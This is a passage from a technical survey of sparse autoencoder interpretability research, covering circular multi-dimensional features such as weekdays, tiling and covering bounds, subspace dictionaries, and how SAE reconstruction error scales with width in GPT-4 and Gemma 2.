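It is much less clear how common these features are. Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 groups of GPT-2 atoms by how irreducible they looked, and the three circles came 9th, 15th and 28th. They found few other groups they could interpret. They don't know whether that is because multi-dimensional features are rare, because most have more than two dimensions, or because their method missed them.

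### How many atoms a circle needs

Suppose a feature takes every value on a circle, and the SAE may use only one atom for it at a time, with a positive or negative coefficient. Each atom then covers the points near the line through it. A point at an angle θ from that line is sin θ times the radius away from it, so an error of at most 0.1 of the radius limits θ to 5.74°. Each line therefore covers 11.5° out of 180°, and the circle needs 16 atoms. For an error of at most 0.01 of the radius, it needs 158. A ReLU latent can't have a negative activation, so an ordinary SAE needs about twice as many, 32 and 315. Two perpendicular atoms used together, with coefficients of either sign, fit every point exactly.

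Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version. Let d stand, for the moment, for the number of dimensions that the feature occupies, not for the length of the activation. If the feature's values lie at a distance t from the centre, and the SAE may use k atoms at a time with k < d, then an error of at most ε requires at least

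C(t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

atoms, where C depends on d and k but not on ε. For the circle the exponent is 1, so ten times the accuracy takes ten times as many atoms, as above. A feature that fills a sphere in eight dimensions needs on the order of ten million atoms at an error of 0.1 if only one is active, about a thousand with two, about ten with four, and exactly eight with eight.

The proof compares areas. Any k atoms span a flat subspace, and the part of the sphere within ε of that subspace is a thin band whose area shrinks as (ε/t)^(d−k). N atoms give at most about N^k such subspaces, and their bands must together cover the feature's values. N^k must therefore grow at least as fast as (t/ε)^(d−k), so N must grow at least as fast as (t/ε)^((d−k)/k).

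The theorem assumes that the feature's values fill at least a patch of the sphere in all its dimensions. A curve doesn't, however many dimensions it bends through. The number of single atoms needed to cover a curve of fixed length grows only in proportion to 1/ε. The years in GPT-2 and the colour loop are curves, so the theorem's much faster growth wouldn't apply to them. It would apply only to features with many independent coordinates, and Engels and colleagues found no clear case of one.

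### Why the two true atoms are unstable

A typical SAE activates dozens of latents per token, so it could easily spend two on a weekday. The L1 penalty discourages it, for the same reason that it favours merging two features that occur together. Take a circle of radius 1 and the loss from the opening section, with λ = 0.1. With evenly spaced atoms and the best possible non-negative coefficients, the point halfway between two neighbouring atoms has the highest loss:

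| Atoms around the circle | Highest loss on the circle |
|---|---|
| 4 (two perpendicular atoms and their opposites) | 0.263 |
| 8 | 0.205 |
| 16 | 0.194 |
| 32 | 0.191 |
| One at every point | 0.190 |

Four atoms could reconstruct every point of the circle perfectly, but when two perpendicular atoms are active, the penalty leaves a shortfall of λ√2 along the diagonal between them. This exceeds λ, so activating a diagonal atom would lower the loss. Dalili and Mahdavi use this to show that the true atoms are unstable. They start from a dictionary that contains the true atoms and one spare, and turn the spare towards the diagonal. The loss stays constant at first and then falls, so training could leave the correct solution without the loss ever rising. However, the spare atom gets no gradient while the loss is constant, so the theorem shows that the path exists but not that training takes it.

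They argue more loosely that the process settles once every direction lies within an angle of about λ/t of some atom, which takes on the order of (t/λ)^(d−1) atoms. With ideal coefficients, an extra atom always lowers the loss slightly, in line with Dorrell's result that a wide enough dictionary can do best with an atom for every data point. But for a circle the benefit soon becomes negligible. Going from 16 atoms to 32 lowers the loss by at most 0.0035 per token that contains the feature, or about 0.0002 for each new atom. Adding a latent for a feature that has none lowers the loss by 0.81 each time that feature occurs. The SAE should therefore use a new latent for the missing feature unless that feature is some 3,700 times rarer than the circle.

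### Dividing the latents among features

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, turn this trade-off into a model of how SAEs scale. They adapted it from earlier work on why neural networks improve with size. Each latent serves one feature, and different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The average loss is then a sum over features,

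p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

where pᵢ is the share of tokens that contain feature i, nᵢ is the number of latents that the SAE gives it, and Lᵢ is the loss on that feature with that many latents. The nᵢ have to add up to the width N, and a good SAE divides them so that the sum is as small as possible.

If every feature is a single direction, one latent is enough for each, so the best use of N latents is to assign one to each of the N most common features. If the frequency pᵢ of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), the remaining features contribute a loss proportional to N^−α.

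If the features are manifolds, extra latents keep helping. Suppose the loss on each falls as n^−β. At the best division no latent would do more good elsewhere, so pᵢ · nᵢ^−(1+β) has the same value for every feature. It follows that nᵢ is proportional to i^−γ, with γ = (1+α)/(1+β), and the outcome depends on which exponent is larger:

- If α < β, then γ is below 1 and the rarer features together claim most of the latents. The number of features found grows in proportion to N, and the loss falls as N^−α.
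- If β < α, then γ is above 1, and a fixed set of common features takes nearly all the latents however wide the SAE becomes. The number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), and the loss falls as N^−β.

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, doubling the width yields 66% more features. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which only the most common feature was a manifold, all others were single directions, and α was 0.5. When β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because the other 97 million latents tiled the manifold. Setting the gain from one more tile equal to the gain from one more feature gives about the same number of features if β is 0.05.

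Rare discrete features and tiled manifolds both produce a loss that falls as a power of the width, so a measured power law isn't enough to tell them apart without independent knowledge of α or β.

Suppose that in this model the list ends after m features, all of them manifolds. Once each has a latent, extra latents can only tile the manifolds more finely, and the loss falls as N^−β from then on. If β < α, it was already falling at that rate, so the end of the list can't be seen in the curve. If α < β, the curve becomes steeper past m. Either way the error keeps falling, whereas with a finite list of single directions it should level off at a floor when the width reaches m.

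### Do real SAEs tile?

Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on artificial shapes to see how large β is. On a circle, the SAEs did tile, and the loss fell slightly until they had a few dozen latents. On hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling slowly at 10,000 latents. There β was about 0.05, so a hundred times as many latents cut the loss by about a fifth.

When the points' distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis. The encoder is probably the reason, because a ReLU latent fires on one side of a straight boundary, which can cut a narrow arc only from a circle of one particular size. A latent that fires within 10° of its atom at radius 1 fires within 60° of it at radius 2, and never fires at radius 0.95. Dalili and Mahdavi's instability result assumes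 a fixed radius and ideal coefficients, so it doesn't cover this case. SAEs that keep the K largest latents compare latents with each other and might tile at every radius, but Michaud and colleagues tested only SAEs with fixed thresholds.

The weekday cone suggests that real features vary in radius, which Michaud and colleagues consider probably the strongest argument against runaway tiling. This variation also fits the small number of atoms in the groups from GPT-2. Dalili and Mahdavi count 9 for the days, 16 for the months, and only 10 for the hundred years.

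Estimates of α don't settle which regime real SAEs are in. Michaud and colleagues found that in SAEs for Gemma 2, the firing frequency of latents falls with rank as a power law with an exponent between −0.57 and −0.74, from which they infer an α of 0.5 to 0.7. By their own formula, however, the exponent should equal −(1+α). That makes α negative, and so smaller than any β, which would put these SAEs in the harmless regime. But the measurement covers only latents ranked between 100 and 10,000, and absorption, merging and tiling can all make latents fire more or less often than the features behind them. A second guess, based on how fast language models improve with size, puts α between 0.07 and 0.34. That is above the β of the eight-dimensional sphere and would mean runaway tiling if real features had that shape.

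Tiles on one manifold should also lie close together, so Michaud and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each Gemma latent and its nearest neighbour. Few latents had a cosine near 1. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97, but in the one SAE where the team examined those neighbours, all of them were dead. This is good evidence against heavy tiling of circles. It is weaker evidence against tiling of higher-dimensional shapes, since 10,000 atoms scattered at random over a sphere in eight dimensions would typically have a nearest neighbour at a cosine of only about 0.94. The team concludes that it can't say which regime real SAEs are in, because it doesn't know the true features' frequencies or shapes.

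### Dictionaries of subspaces

If the problem is that each latent has a single direction, a dictionary could consist of subspaces instead. Dalili and Mahdavi built one, the Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA). Its latents are grouped, and the several atoms in each group span a subspace. On each token, the SASA keeps the few groups that respond most strongly and uses all their coefficients. Instead of an L1 penalty on the coefficients, it has a penalty on each group's combined encoder and decoder that pushes unneeded dimensions to zero.

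This penalty reverses the incentive to tile. If one group represents a whole circle of radius 1 and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the loss is 0.19. If two groups share the circle, each taking two opposite quarters, each group still has to cover both dimensions of the plane, so both add to the penalty and the loss rises to about 0.33. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, with groups that are large enough and a penalty that isn't too strong, every optimal solution uses a single group for the feature and spans exactly the right subspace. Optimal solutions differ only in which group they use and how its axes are rotated.

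The theorem covers one feature at a time, at a fixed radius, with one active group. For whole activations, the paper assumes, as the older recovery theorems do, that there is a finite list of m nearly perpendicular subspaces, of which at most s are active. It requires s < (1 + 1/μ)/2, where μ is the largest cosine between directions in different subspaces. At μ = 0.3, that allows at most two active features per token.

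The paper also claims that a SASA needs less training text. For a circle in GPT-2, at an error of 0.1, it guarantees that about 530,000 tokens are enough to train a SASA, while its lower bound for training 16 separate atoms is under 100 tokens. Comparing these two bounds begins to favour subspaces only at around seven dimensions, if C is close to 1.

The experiments measured absorption on the first-letter task. The ordinary SAEs in this comparison came from other researchers:

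| Model | Training tokens, SAE and SASA | L0, SAE and SASA | Absorption, SAE | Absorption, SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 million, 150 million | 60, 60 | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 1 billion, 500 million | 285, 80 | 24.0% | 18.3% |

The gap in GPT-2 is large, but the two SAEs differ in more than their design. When Dalili and Mahdavi trained several kinds of SAE on the same GPT-2 data with the same number of tokens, the absorption rate was 11.4% for the best ordinary SAE, which keeps the K largest latents, and 4.6% for the SASA. The SASA also explained slightly more of the variance, 99.3% against 98.9%. On Mistral the improvement is modest, and the ordinary SAE has a much higher L0. That should have helped it, because Chanin and colleagues found that absorption falls as L0 rises. But an active group holds several numbers and an active latent holds only one, so the two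 L0 values may not measure the same thing. The comparison also left out Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption too. The task doesn't test whether the groups recover manifolds, because the first letter of a word is a feature with one direction.

The evidence on that point is a single group in the GPT-2 SASA. It has six atoms and fires on days, months, years and seasons, which lie in separate regions of its subspace, with the seasons in cyclic order. Dalili and Mahdavi count this as a success, because the ordinary SAE needed 35 atoms for the days, months and years. But Engels and colleagues had found a separate circle for each of those three. If the circles are three features, the group has merged them, as ordinary SAEs merge directions. The uniqueness theorem doesn't rule out such merging, because it covers only one feature. The limit on active groups favors it, since features that share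 a group count only once toward the limit. The group size chosen for a subspace dictionary can still affect where one feature ends and the next begins.

### Captured, shattered or diluted

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how ordinary SAEs represent such shapes. They model an activation as a sum of points from a few manifolds out of a finite set, without claiming that networks satisfy this model. They say an SAE captures a manifold if the same small group of atoms reconstructs every point on it. They prove that this happens if the dictionary contains atoms that span the manifold's subspace, the reconstruction is good enough, and no two atoms have a cosine above 1/(2k−1), where k is the number of dimensions of the subspace. For a circle, k is 2, so the limit is 1/3. The theorem assumes ideal coefficients and doesn't show that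 training will produce such a dictionary.

Bhalla and colleagues built data from known manifolds in 128 dimensions and trained SAEs with 512 latents on it at different levels of sparsity. With very few latents active per token, the SAEs split the manifolds among unrelated latents. They captured the manifolds best with about four active. With many active, several redundant latents fired on each point and none was specific to anything. Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution. The SAEs therefore represented the same data in three different ways, depending on a sparsity level that the researcher chooses.

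They find that SAEs for real language models are mostly diluted. Dalili and Mahdavi present their instability theorem as the explanation, but a dictionary with one active atom for each patch is closer to shattering than to dilution. Dilution arises when an SAE has more active latents than a manifold needs.

Manifolds can still be recovered from diluted dictionaries. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a model from physics that gives every pair of latents a coupling, positive if the two tend to fire together and negative if they tend not to. On synthetic data, the groups of strongly coupled latents matched the true manifolds, and reconstructing from one group at a time restored their shapes. On a real model, the method found known manifolds and some new ones, although latents that respond to several unrelated things make it unreliable. It can find families of latents that Engels and colleagues' cosine-similarity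 grouping would miss. If the number of groups stayed the same as SAEs got wider, that would be evidence for a short list of manifolds.

Manifolds could also explain why SAEs from different training runs learn different atoms. Many sets of atoms can cover a circle equally well, so two SAEs could represent the same feature differently without either being wrong.

### A ring or seven spokes

The number of features depends on whether the weekday circle is a continuum or a set of seven points. A sceptic can doubt that these differ, arguing that tiling one continuous feature amounts to the same thing as separating many similar discrete ones. Computers store numbers with finite precision, so every feature is discrete, but exact numbers would hardly change what the network does, so every feature is also continuous.

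The reply is right about steps as small as rounding errors, but a circle can have much larger gaps. Engels and colleagues noticed that the days of the week in their plots cluster at seven corners with nothing between them. When they put "very early" or "very late" before the day's name, the point moved slightly towards the previous or next day, which suggested that the circle might represent time continuously.

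Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activations for each weekday, drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and moved activations along it in equal steps at layer 2. The later layers hardly responded to movement near a weekday, but their response changed quickly between two weekdays, so the output changed in jumps. When they moved activations at layer 28, close to the output, the change was smooth. That may be why earlier experiments pointed to a continuum, including one in which Bhalla and colleagues report a smooth change between Wednesday and Thursday.

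They also looked for anything that might occupy the gaps:

- Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large move in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.
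- Uncertainty between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", didn't place the activation between them. It stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre, by 21% to 27% when the two were equally likely.
- In ordinary web text the points for one day were widely scattered. But when the researchers swapped in the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven versions, most of the scatter disappeared and seven clusters remained. The preceding text had shifted all seven days together.

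The region of weak response around each weekday also extends inwards and outwards from the circle, so the regions form seven spokes. A spoke is a direction along which the strength can vary, which is what an atom represents. The weekdays would then fit an ordinary dictionary with one atom for "a day of the week" and seven for the individual days. This is consistent with Engels and colleagues' definition, taken strictly, because a line along one spoke misses the other six, as with the breeds of dog. The covering bound does not apply, because seven atoms suffice at any accuracy. However, neighbouring spokes have cosines of about 0.6, which is far too high for the recovery theorems.

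The results of the experiments that replaced a day's position on the circle are as consistent with seven directions as with a plane. The argument for treating the plane as a single unit depends on the model using the angle to calculate, but Gupta and colleagues cite other work in which a model represented a cyclic concept as a circle without computing with it. They also note that correlations in the training text alone can produce such circles.

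Gupta and colleagues infer discrete states partly from weak responses, and they caution that researchers don't yet know what causes these stable regions. Part of the pattern comes from the model's readiness to output weekday names, although some of it remained when they removed those words. Weekdays are also the case most likely to be discrete, since there is no day between Monday and Tuesday. But the experiment suggests a test that doesn't depend on floating-point numbers. Researchers can look for activations between the known values and check whether later layers respond to them in steps or gradually. Gupta and colleagues leave that test to future work for colour and other concepts that vary continuously. If later layers respond gradually to those concepts, no finite number of atoms, used one at a time, will describe them exactly, and a finite dictionary would have to list shapes instead.

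## GPT-4 and Gemma 2: how reconstruction error falls with width

An SAE can keep lowering its reconstruction error a little by adding latents if the activations contain continuous shapes for it to tile, but if they are built from a list of m single directions, latents beyond the m-th should not help. Plotting error against width therefore looks like the most direct test of a finite list. Researchers at OpenAI fitted such a curve at one layer of GPT-4 in 2024, and a group in Queensland fitted curves at all 68 layers of two Gemma models in 2026.

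### The curve for a list of m directions

In Michaud and colleagues' model, if every feature is a single direction, the features that an SAE of width n misses contribute an error proportional to n^−α. If the list ends after m features, the share that would have come from features beyond m is absent, and the error is close to

L(n) = A(n^−α − m^−α) + B

for widths below m, where B is the part of the activation that lies outside the list. At width m the bracket reaches zero, and the error stays at B from there on.

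At widths below m, a finite feature list only subtracts a constant, A·m^−α, from the formula. A power law plus a constant therefore fits these widths equally well whether the list has a billion features or infinitely many, and the fitted constant is B − A·m^−α. The list's finite length shows only when the SAE is wider than the list, because the curve has a corner at m and is flat beyond it.

### The law for GPT-4

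Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs that keep only the k largest latents on each token. The activations came from the residual stream five sixths of the way through GPT-4. The team wanted a layer near the end, which should contain many features without being specialised in predicting the next token. They scaled the error so that always guessing the average activation scores 1. For SAEs trained until the error stopped improving, they fitted

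L(n, k) = A(k) · n^−α(k) + B(k)

- The term A(k) · n^−α(k) is the error that more width can remove. A(k) is exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k) and sets its size.
- The exponent α(k) is 0.017 + 0.042 ln k, so width helps more when more latents are active. With 32 active latents the exponent is 0.163, and halving this part of the error takes about 71 times as many latents. With 128 active latents it is 0.221, and halving takes about 23 times as many.
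- B(k) is exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k). This is the error floor, the error that remains at a given k however wide the dictionary becomes. It is 0.199 with 32 active latents and 0.177 with 128.

With 32 active latents, the fitted constants give these errors:

| Width | Part that width can remove | Floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.220 | 0.199 | 0.419 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.157 | 0.199 | 0.356 |
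| 16,777,216 | 0.100 | 0.199 | 0.299 |

The last row is an extrapolation. The team trained an SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens, but lacked the computing power to train it to convergence and left it out of the series used to fit this law. The tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as n^0.65, so an SAE 16 times as wide needs about six times as much text. Replacing GPT-4's activations with the 16-million-latent SAE's reconstruction reduced GPT-4's text prediction to about the level of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

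Only 7% of the latents in this SAE were dead, compared with 65% in Anthropic's 34M SAE, which is more evidence that Anthropic's dead latents were a training problem. But Gao and colleagues kept latents alive partly by adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct whatever the others miss. This term trains them whether or not any features remain to be found, so the roughly 15 million live latents don't establish that GPT-4 has that many features.

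### A short list or a long one

If GPT-4 had only 131,072 features, the error with 32 active latents should have stayed near 0.42 at every greater width, whereas the power law predicts a fall to 0.36 at a width of one million. The team describes a clean power law with no corner where the error levels off, which counts against a dictionary that small.

SAEs merge features that occur together, which lowers the error without finding new features, so the falling error is weaker evidence against a finite dictionary. A dictionary of 10,000 directions has about 50 million pairs, more than the widest of these SAEs could cover. Gao and colleagues also note that errors at different widths aren't fairly comparable, because choosing k latents from a longer list carries more information.

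A large finite dictionary easily fits the curve. If the dictionary had a billion features, the error with 32 active latents would follow the fitted law exactly up to that width and then stay at 0.250. The last doubling before that width would lower the error by only 2.4%, so even with SAEs trained on both sides of it, detecting the limit would require distinguishing a 2.4% drop from no drop.

The team also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family need wider SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error, and that the error falls more slowly with width for these models. If a finite feature dictionary exists, it probably grows with model size.

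### What the floor might be

A finite feature list doesn't help explain the floor. The fitted constant is B − A·m^−α, so B, the error that remains once every feature has a latent, must be larger than that constant. If GPT-4 has a finite list of single directions, 32 of them leave at least a fifth of the variance unreconstructed.

Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor, because a wide enough SAE can reconstruct anything, even with one active latent, as the trivial list does. B is therefore only the value that the error seems to approach over the widths they trained, not its true limit. Including B made their fits substantially better.

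They don't claim to fully understand this, but they hypothesize that activations contain components with varying amounts of structure, and that error falls more slowly on the less structured ones. As an extreme case, they trained SAEs on 768-dimensional random noise. The error fell with dictionary width n as n^−0.04, compared with about n^−0.26 for GPT-2 Small, which also has 768-dimensional activations. At these rates, a dictionary 1,000 times as wide would remove about a quarter of the error on noise and five sixths of the error on GPT-2. The error on activations that mix the two would follow a curve much like a power law plus a constant.

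The floor could also consist of ordinary features left out because the SAE limits how many latents can be active on each token. A list of single directions would then be complete, but the SAE would still miss part of the activation on tokens with many active features. If that were the main cause, raising the limit from 32 to 128 should lower the floor a good deal, but the floor falls by only 11%. Very many faint features could still produce such a slow decline.

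### Error that stays constant

Joshua Engels, who had led the work on weekday circles, took up the question of what the floor consists of. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, assume that an activation is a sparse sum from a finite list of directions plus a dense part, meaning anything that doesn't fit in a low-dimensional linear subspace. The error of an SAE then has three sources:

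error = features without a latent + dense part + mistakes the SAE introduces

Only the missing features should shrink as the SAE gets wider.

To separate the sources of error, the team used SAEs that other researchers had released for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE, they fitted a matrix on 150,000 activations to predict the error vector from the activation, and tested it on another 97,000. The matrices explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. The team calls the part a matrix predicts linear error and the rest nonlinear error. If missing features lie in directions that the SAE hardly uses, a matrix can recover them from the activation. The SAE's own mistakes are harder to predict this way because they depend on which latents fire.

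At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the linear error shrank as the SAEs got wider, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant for a given L0. At four other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width, though those layers have few SAEs to compare. Wide and narrow SAEs also reconstructed mostly the same tokens badly. This is hard to explain if the error comes mainly from rare features missing from the SAEs, because each new latent should then reduce the error on tokens that contain its feature.

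Engels and colleagues also tested whether a weak encoder causes the constant error. For one set of SAEs, they kept the atoms and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a relative of matching pursuit. This lowered the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% and hardly changed the nonlinear part. So, at least with these atoms, a weak encoder is not the main source of the constant error, though the atoms themselves could be wrong.

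They believe that the nonlinear error contains few undiscovered features, but the evidence for this is modest. New SAEs trained on each kind of error explained 41% of the variance in the nonlinear error and 46% in the linear error, so the nonlinear error still contains a fair amount of structure. The latents for the nonlinear error were about five percentage points less interpretable. Both kinds of error also harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

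The method also fails on one kind of data with a known finite list of features. It worked when the team built test activations from an SAE's own atoms and added noise: its noise estimates correlated at 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts added. Then they made activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, about 100 at a time, with frequencies that followed a power law, and imitated narrower SAEs by leaving some directions out. The data had no dense part and the imitated SAEs made no mistakes, so the nonlinear error should have been zero. The estimated nonlinear error was instead largest when an intermediate number of directions were missing, and smaller when few or most were missing.

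If an SAE has learned nothing, its error is the whole activation, which a matrix predicts perfectly. If it has learned everything, there is no error. Between these extremes, the matrix has to separate missing directions from learned ones that overlap with them, and it can't do so cleanly in 4,000 dimensions. Missing features can therefore appear as nonlinear error. Near the middle of this range, adding latents would change the nonlinear error little, so a constant value over a range of widths need not mean that the error is unrelated to missing features. Engels and colleagues point out that random directions are known to imitate real activations poorly, which is a fair defence, but the features in a finite list need not resemble an SAE's atoms either.

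### Two widths per layer in Gemma 2

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, offer another explanation, that SAEs struggle because activations lie on curved surfaces. They cite the constant error in the middle layers, where earlier work had found that activations vary in the most independent directions. They tested their explanation on Gemma Scope, the predecessor of Gemma Scope 2, but didn't repeat the split into linear and nonlinear error. Gemma Scope has 844 SAEs for the residual stream of Gemma 2, covering 26 layers of the 2B model and 42 of the 9B model.

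Most layers have SAEs of only two widths, 16,000 and 65,000 in the smaller model and 16,000 and 128,000 in the larger one. The floor can't be estimated from two widths, so Zaher and colleagues fitted the law without it at every layer:

ln L = a + b ln n + c ln k + g ln n · ln k

The exponent at a given sparsity is then −(b + g ln k), and they mostly report it at k = 50. Wherever both estimates exist, it is within 0.01 of the slope of the straight line between the two widths. Since some power law passes through any two points, the exponent at most layers measures how much the error fell between two widths and does not show whether the curve has a floor or a corner. At the first two layers of the 9B model, the wider SAE had the higher error at k = 50.

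The exponent is high at the first layers, low in the middle and highest about five sixths of the way through, where it comes within about 0.03 of the 0.181 that Gao's constants give for GPT-4 at k = 50. But the GPT-4 exponent comes from a law with an error floor and the Gemma exponents come from one without, so the two match less closely than these figures suggest. When the Gemma team fitted a law with a floor at three layers of the 2B model, the exponents rose to between 0.38 and 0.40.

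### Dimension and curvature

To describe the shape of the activations at each layer, Zaher and colleagues took 50,000 of them and compared each with its neighbours. Two of their four measurements matter most:

- Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which activations vary locally. They estimate it from how much farther away a point's second-nearest neighbour is than its nearest. In many dimensions the two distances are nearly the same.
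- Curvature compares two neighbourhoods. They fit a flat subspace, with as many dimensions as the intrinsic dimension, to a point's 30 nearest neighbours and record the share of variance outside it. They then do the same with 200 neighbours. If the surface bends, the larger neighbourhood should leave more outside.

They then tested how well these numbers predict the exponent at unseen layers. They split the layers into four blocks of consecutive layers, left out one block at a time along with the layer on each side of it, and fitted a regression to the rest. For comparison, they tried five kinds of curve that use only a layer's depth. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than guessing the average exponent, and a negative score means worse than guessing the average.

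| Predictor | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Best curve in depth alone | −0.29 | 0.18 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Curvature | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Intrinsic dimension and curvature | 0.83 | 0.96 |

A regression on curvature alone, fitted to one model's layers, also predicted the other model's exponents well, with scores of 0.92 and 0.97.

Depth was a weak baseline to compare with geometry here, because polynomials extrapolate poorly beyond the layers they were fitted to. When the team first removed a flexible curve in depth, which accounted for about 99% of the variation, geometry did not predict the remainder. Depth also did not predict what geometry left unexplained. Within one model, depth and geometry carry almost the same information. The test also left out other properties that could be measured at the unseen layer itself.

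A list of straight directions can also raise the curvature score. Suppose each neighbour of a point differs from it by a different rare feature, and these features have perpendicular directions and equal strength. A flat 20-dimensional subspace then covers 20 of the 30 nearest neighbours and leaves a third of the variance outside. With 200 neighbours, it leaves 90% outside. The score is high in both cases although nothing is curved, so even a perfect prediction from it wouldn't show that curved shapes cause the slow decline.

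### Floors at six layers

Only three layers of each model have sparse autoencoders at enough widths, up to a million latents, to fit an error floor. Within each model, the layers with higher intrinsic dimension and curvature had higher floors. This ordering would occur by chance one time in six for one model and one time in 36 for both, so the team rightly calls the evidence suggestive.

Undertraining of the wider SAEs could produce part of the floor. Google DeepMind trained the narrowest of these SAEs on 4 billion tokens and those with a million latents on 16 billion. By Gao's rule, the million-latent SAEs would have needed about 60 billion tokens to converge. An undertrained wide SAE has a higher error than it would at convergence, so the curve flattens early.

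Before fitting the floors, the team also discarded 19 of 212 data points, mostly at the two largest widths. In nine cases the error rose with width. The other ten had an implausible slope or an error that fell faster as width grew, which is impossible under a power law with a positive floor. A finite list could produce that pattern if little of the activation lies outside it, because the error then drops ever more steeply as the width approaches m. Removing ten points is unlikely to have hidden such a drop, but the filter was based on the power law, so the remaining data can't be used to test that law against a finite list.

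Across the three layers of the 2B model, the exponent fitted without a floor fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature rose, while the exponent fitted with a floor barely changed. Curvature therefore seems to predict the exponent mainly by predicting how soon the error curve flattens.

To separate the effects of curvature and dimension, Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial surfaces in 128 dimensions. Each surface had an intrinsic dimension between 4 and 16 and a separately chosen curvature, and 13 were exactly flat. They trained SAEs with 32 active latents and between 256 and 4,096 latents in total, all under the same stopping rule. Among the 113 curved surfaces with at least seven dimensions, dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell with width, and curvature alone explained 9%. For the error at the largest width, curvature explained 51% and dimension 23%.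 The SAEs reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly, as expected, because 32 latents are more than enough to span 16 dimensions.

The cutoff at seven dimensions follows from counting directions. Near any point, a surface with d dimensions needs d directions for its flat approximation and up to d(d + 1)/2 more for its curvature. The total is up to 27 for d = 6, which 32 active latents can cover, and up to 35 for d = 7, which is more than 32. At the six Gemma layers, the intrinsic dimension is between about 15 and 26, so a curved surface could need 135 directions or more, well above an L0 of 50.

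Curvature can therefore make an SAE's reconstruction error fall more slowly as width grows. The experiment doesn't show whether this happens in Gemma, because none of the artificial data was made by combining a few directions at a time from a long list. Such data might leave a similar error at these widths.

Zaher and colleagues argue in an appendix that bending leaves an error that even infinitely many atoms can't remove. But as Gao and colleagues had noted, with infinitely many atoms, one could point at each activation, which would remove the error. In their conclusion, Zaher and colleagues claim only that width reduces the error slowly over the range that people can train, and they leave open what happens beyond it. The error on a curved surface would then have no floor, but its slow decline couldn't be told apart from a floor using a handful of widths.

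## Dictionaries of unlimited width, and a small network with a known answer

The error curves for GPT-4 and Gemma 2 don't show where the slow decline ends, but for the L1 loss we can work out the best solution at unlimited width. It has one atom for nearly every data point, which suggests that features keep splitting without limit. However, when researchers in Amsterdam trained wider and wider SAEs on a tiny network, the number of features levelled off.

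### The lowest loss any dictionary can reach

Take one activation at distance r from the bias c, the constant vector that an SAE adds to every reconstruction. Suppose some dictionary reconstructs the activation with an error of length e. The active atoms together must then cover a distance of at least r − e. Each atom has length one, so their coefficients must add up to at least r − e as well. The loss on this activation is therefore at least

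e² + 2λ(r − e)

which is smallest at e = λ, where it equals 2λr − λ². With that bias, no dictionary of any width can do better.

A single atom that points from c toward the activation, with a coefficient of r − λ, reaches this limit exactly. A dictionary with one such atom for every data point is therefore optimal. Dorrell derives this from 2008 work by Francis Bach, Julien Mairal and Jean Ponce on a closely related problem. By the triangle inequality, the limit cannot be reached if two atoms with different directions are active on the same activation. So at unlimited width the optimum represents no activation as a sum of features, although the method assumes that activations are such sums.

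If an activation's distance r from the bias is at most λ, the loss is lowest when every latent is off and the error is r, so the dictionary needs no atom for that activation.

### Counting rays

Activations that lie in the same direction from c can share an atom, so the smallest optimal dictionary has one atom for each distinct direction from c to a data point farther away than λ. Training sets c to minimize the total loss. When λ is small, the loss on each point is close to 2λr, so the best c is the point with the smallest total distance to the data. This point is the geometric median, which in one dimension is the ordinary median.

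If the data consist of a single number per point, there are only two rays from the median, one in each direction. Dorrell allowed ten latents for data of this kind, but only two became active, with opposite atoms. When more than half of the points share the lowest value, the median equals that value and one ray is enough. This may explain why other researchers found latents in Gemma 2 SAEs that fire on 10% to 50% of tokens and come in pairs with opposite atoms. A property present more than half the time gets two latents, one for high values and one for low.

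The ray count also matches the number of active latents in two dimensions. Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on synthetic data in the shape of a cross. Only four became active, one for each arm, because the geometric median lies where the arms meet. Every point on a circle lies on a different ray, which fits the tiling that Michaud and colleagues saw.

With the L1 loss, splitting stops at the true list of features if each data point contains only one feature and the features' lines meet at the bias. If both lines of the cross could be active at once, the points would fill the area between the arms and nearly every point would need its own ray, although the data would still come from the same two lines. Language-model activations are like this, since dozens of features may be active on a token and two tokens will hardly ever contain the same features in exactly the same proportions.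 The number of rays is then about the number of tokens, however many features the model has.

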